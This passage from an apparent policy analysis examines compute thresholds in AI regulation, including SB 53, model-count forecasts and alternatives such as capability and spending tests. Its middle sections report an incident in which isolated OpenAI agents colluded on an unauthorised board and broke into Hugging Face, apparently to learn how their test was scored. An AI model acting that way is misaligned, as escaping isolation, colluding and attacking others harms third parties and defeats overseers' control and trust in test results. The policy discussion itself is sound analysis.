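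Outsiders also can't compare losses between companies, because each company uses its own data. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of text from its own code, according to Cotra and Denain. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. An independent body could keep a secret set of test documents and measure every company's base models on it. But companies would have to give the body access to unreleased models, and different ways of splitting text into tokens would still complicate the comparison.

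A fixed limit on loss could go out of date as quickly as a limit on compute. The line Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a drop that would take 15 months at the earlier rate and about two months at the later rate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

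California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but the state decided that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

That threshold almost certainly concerns harm and not compute. The text of SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
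- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A break-in at a software company is unlikely to injure anyone or to reach the law's level of catastrophic harm, which includes property damage above $1 billion, so the first three categories probably don't apply. The deception category fits better, since the agents got round the isolation OpenAI had set up. But it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception, and it is debatable whether a cybersecurity test counts as one. The state would also have had to show the greater catastrophic risk that the category requires.

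The case is therefore weak evidence against the compute threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts already believed in October 2025 that OpenAI had models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law probably applied to the company. A threshold of 10²⁵ would not have made this incident reportable, but a broader definition of an incident might have.

However, the break-in supports the objection about what happens after training. Much of the danger came from many copies working together, and a model's training compute is the same whether its developer runs one copy or 1,200.

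Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that both bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties, including annual outside audits. An early draft of SB 53 was also stricter than the final law. According to the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing independent audits planned for 2030, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

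On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports. The order gave them about two months to recommend rules on outside audits, shutdown and incident reporting. The state published the results on 18 November. Its main recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that California should

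- set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving companies to write their own
- require independent safety testing throughout training, development and use
- broaden incident reporting
- make companies prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency
- have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input

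These proposals address the failures in the Hugging Face case more directly than a new compute threshold would. The legislature would still have to pass most of them, and new California laws normally take effect the following January. Standards for "all AI companies" would also have to spare small ones from tests meant for the largest, so some measure of size would probably return. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

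### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast, with 90% ranges, that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, because more developers could afford runs of that size.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would mean about 56 models at the end of 2028 if they are year-end counts, or 106 if they are counts for the start of each year. Both numbers fall within Kumar and Manning's range, but the two forecasts probably rely on the same outside estimates of training compute, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

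Later evidence suggests that the forecast for 10²⁶ is too high. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass that threshold, in February 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts thought only a few models had done so but that other major companies would soon follow. Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models had not passed the threshold.

To gauge the possible error, suppose outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of four, and the compute of leading models grows 4.5-fold a year. Each model would then cross the threshold about 11 months later than forecast. Epoch AI's projection implies that the number of models above 10²⁶ grows about 1.9-fold a year, so the delay would reduce Kumar and Manning's range from 45–148 to about 25–83. Most other developers have not disclosed their totals, and if the estimates for them are sound, the correction should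 be much smaller.

The forecast for 10²⁵ should be less sensitive to errors in compute estimates. If outsiders estimate that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but it really took 7 × 10²⁵, it falls below the American threshold but is still well above the European one. Estimates would have to be wrong by much more before many frontier models fell below the EU threshold.

The number of models also overstates a regulator's workload, because models that share a base model can share much of their documentation and testing. The number of developers is a better guide. Few companies can pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but a run of 10²⁵ costs a tenth as much, so far more companies can reach that threshold.

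### Moving or replacing the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations combined with a test of company size is probably the best immediate change to how regulators decide which developers to regulate. They could then use capability tests to decide how closely to supervise each model. The other proposals fix real faults but are harder to apply or serve a different purpose.

The table shows how three possible thresholds would apply to some models discussed earlier. Assuming Grok 4 is the largest run, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

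| Model | Operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above a tenth of the largest run | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Nesov's revised guess) | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### A lower threshold

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. Legislators could adopt it by changing one number, and it would cover frontier models made with efficient methods. Keeping the revenue test would spare most of the smaller companies that can afford such a run.

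Lowering the threshold would help only briefly. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability three- to sixfold a year, a tenfold lower threshold makes up for only 15 to 25 months of progress. Legislators would soon have to lower it again, and each cut would cover more ordinary models. DeepSeek-V3 alarmed the industry even though its training used only a third of 10²⁵ operations.

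Amending the thresholds quickly would help. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and that the AI Act lists more efficient methods and hardware as reasons to do so. California's law requires only an annual review.

#### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay nearly constant.

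However, a developer often wouldn't know whether the rule applied to it, because the largest run may belong to a competitor that keeps its compute secret. A regulator could collect the totals privately and publish the resulting threshold, but it would need reports from companies that the rule might not cover.

A large run by one company would also exempt other companies from their duties. If Anthropic's next run takes 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, as Nesov guesses, the threshold would triple to 1.5 × 10²⁶. A new model like Opus 4 would no longer be covered, though it could do just as much harm. The relative threshold suits a regulator with a fixed staff, but is a poor choice where the danger depends on an absolute level of skill, such as the ability to help make a weapon.

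#### Capability tests

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about burdening harmless models, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. A good capability test would rank o3 above GPT-4.5 and identify a dangerous distilled model even if it was trained with very little compute.

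According to Faisal, Kaplan also favours tests, but would combine three measures: a score for overall capability after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Together, these come closer to measuring danger than an overall score alone, because a high average is a poor guide to whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

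But most of these tests happen too late for a developer to learn its duties before training. The results also depend on how much reasoning time the model gets, which tools it has and how hard the testers try. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, apparently to learn how their own test worked, so testers can't assume that a model will behave in a test as it would in ordinary use. If hundreds of models may need testing, compute is still a sensible way for the regulator to choose which to examine first.

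#### Rules for whole companies

Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations instead of arguing about the exact compute of each model. Such rules could cover experiments, unreleased teacher models and internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Michigan's House Bill 4668 is a simple example. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, with no test of operations.

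Spending tests have the accounting problems described earlier. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.576 million by DeepSeek's own calculation, just above Michigan's lower figure. Whether the company spent $100 million in a year depends on whether you count its chip purchases, which SemiAnalysis put at well over $1 billion, or only the rental value of the computing it used for research. A small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's would probably not meet any of the spending tests.

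The Reason Foundation prefers a narrow and flexible scope, partly because developers could face different rules from state to state if each state used its own test. That is a fair argument for using the same test everywhere, but not for choosing 10²⁶ operations as the test.

Legislators could instead regulate particular uses of AI, an option Epoch AI lists. This suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the risk depends on the employer's system. Such rules wouldn't have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

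#### Limits on how companies use compute

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting how much compute AI companies use to make their systems more capable. Such a limit would slow development, whereas a threshold only decides which developers or models have legal duties. The limit could cover reinforcement learning, experiments and distillation together, so a company would gain little by moving compute between them.

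It is hard to decide which work counts toward a limit. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to call it safety work. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than miss useful capability research. They reject the simplest rule, which is to count everything an AI company does, because it would leave no protected compute for safety research and could restrict outside access to models.

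An inspector would need detailed internal records to enforce such a limit. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of compute allocation, so some of these records exist. But Anthropic chose its own categories, and a binding rule would need definitions that all companies apply in the same way.

Narrower limits could target only the use of AI in AI research. According to Faisal, Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in AI research. California's review recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement. These limits are easier to define than a limit on all capability research, but companies could still improve their models with human researchers and older AI systems.
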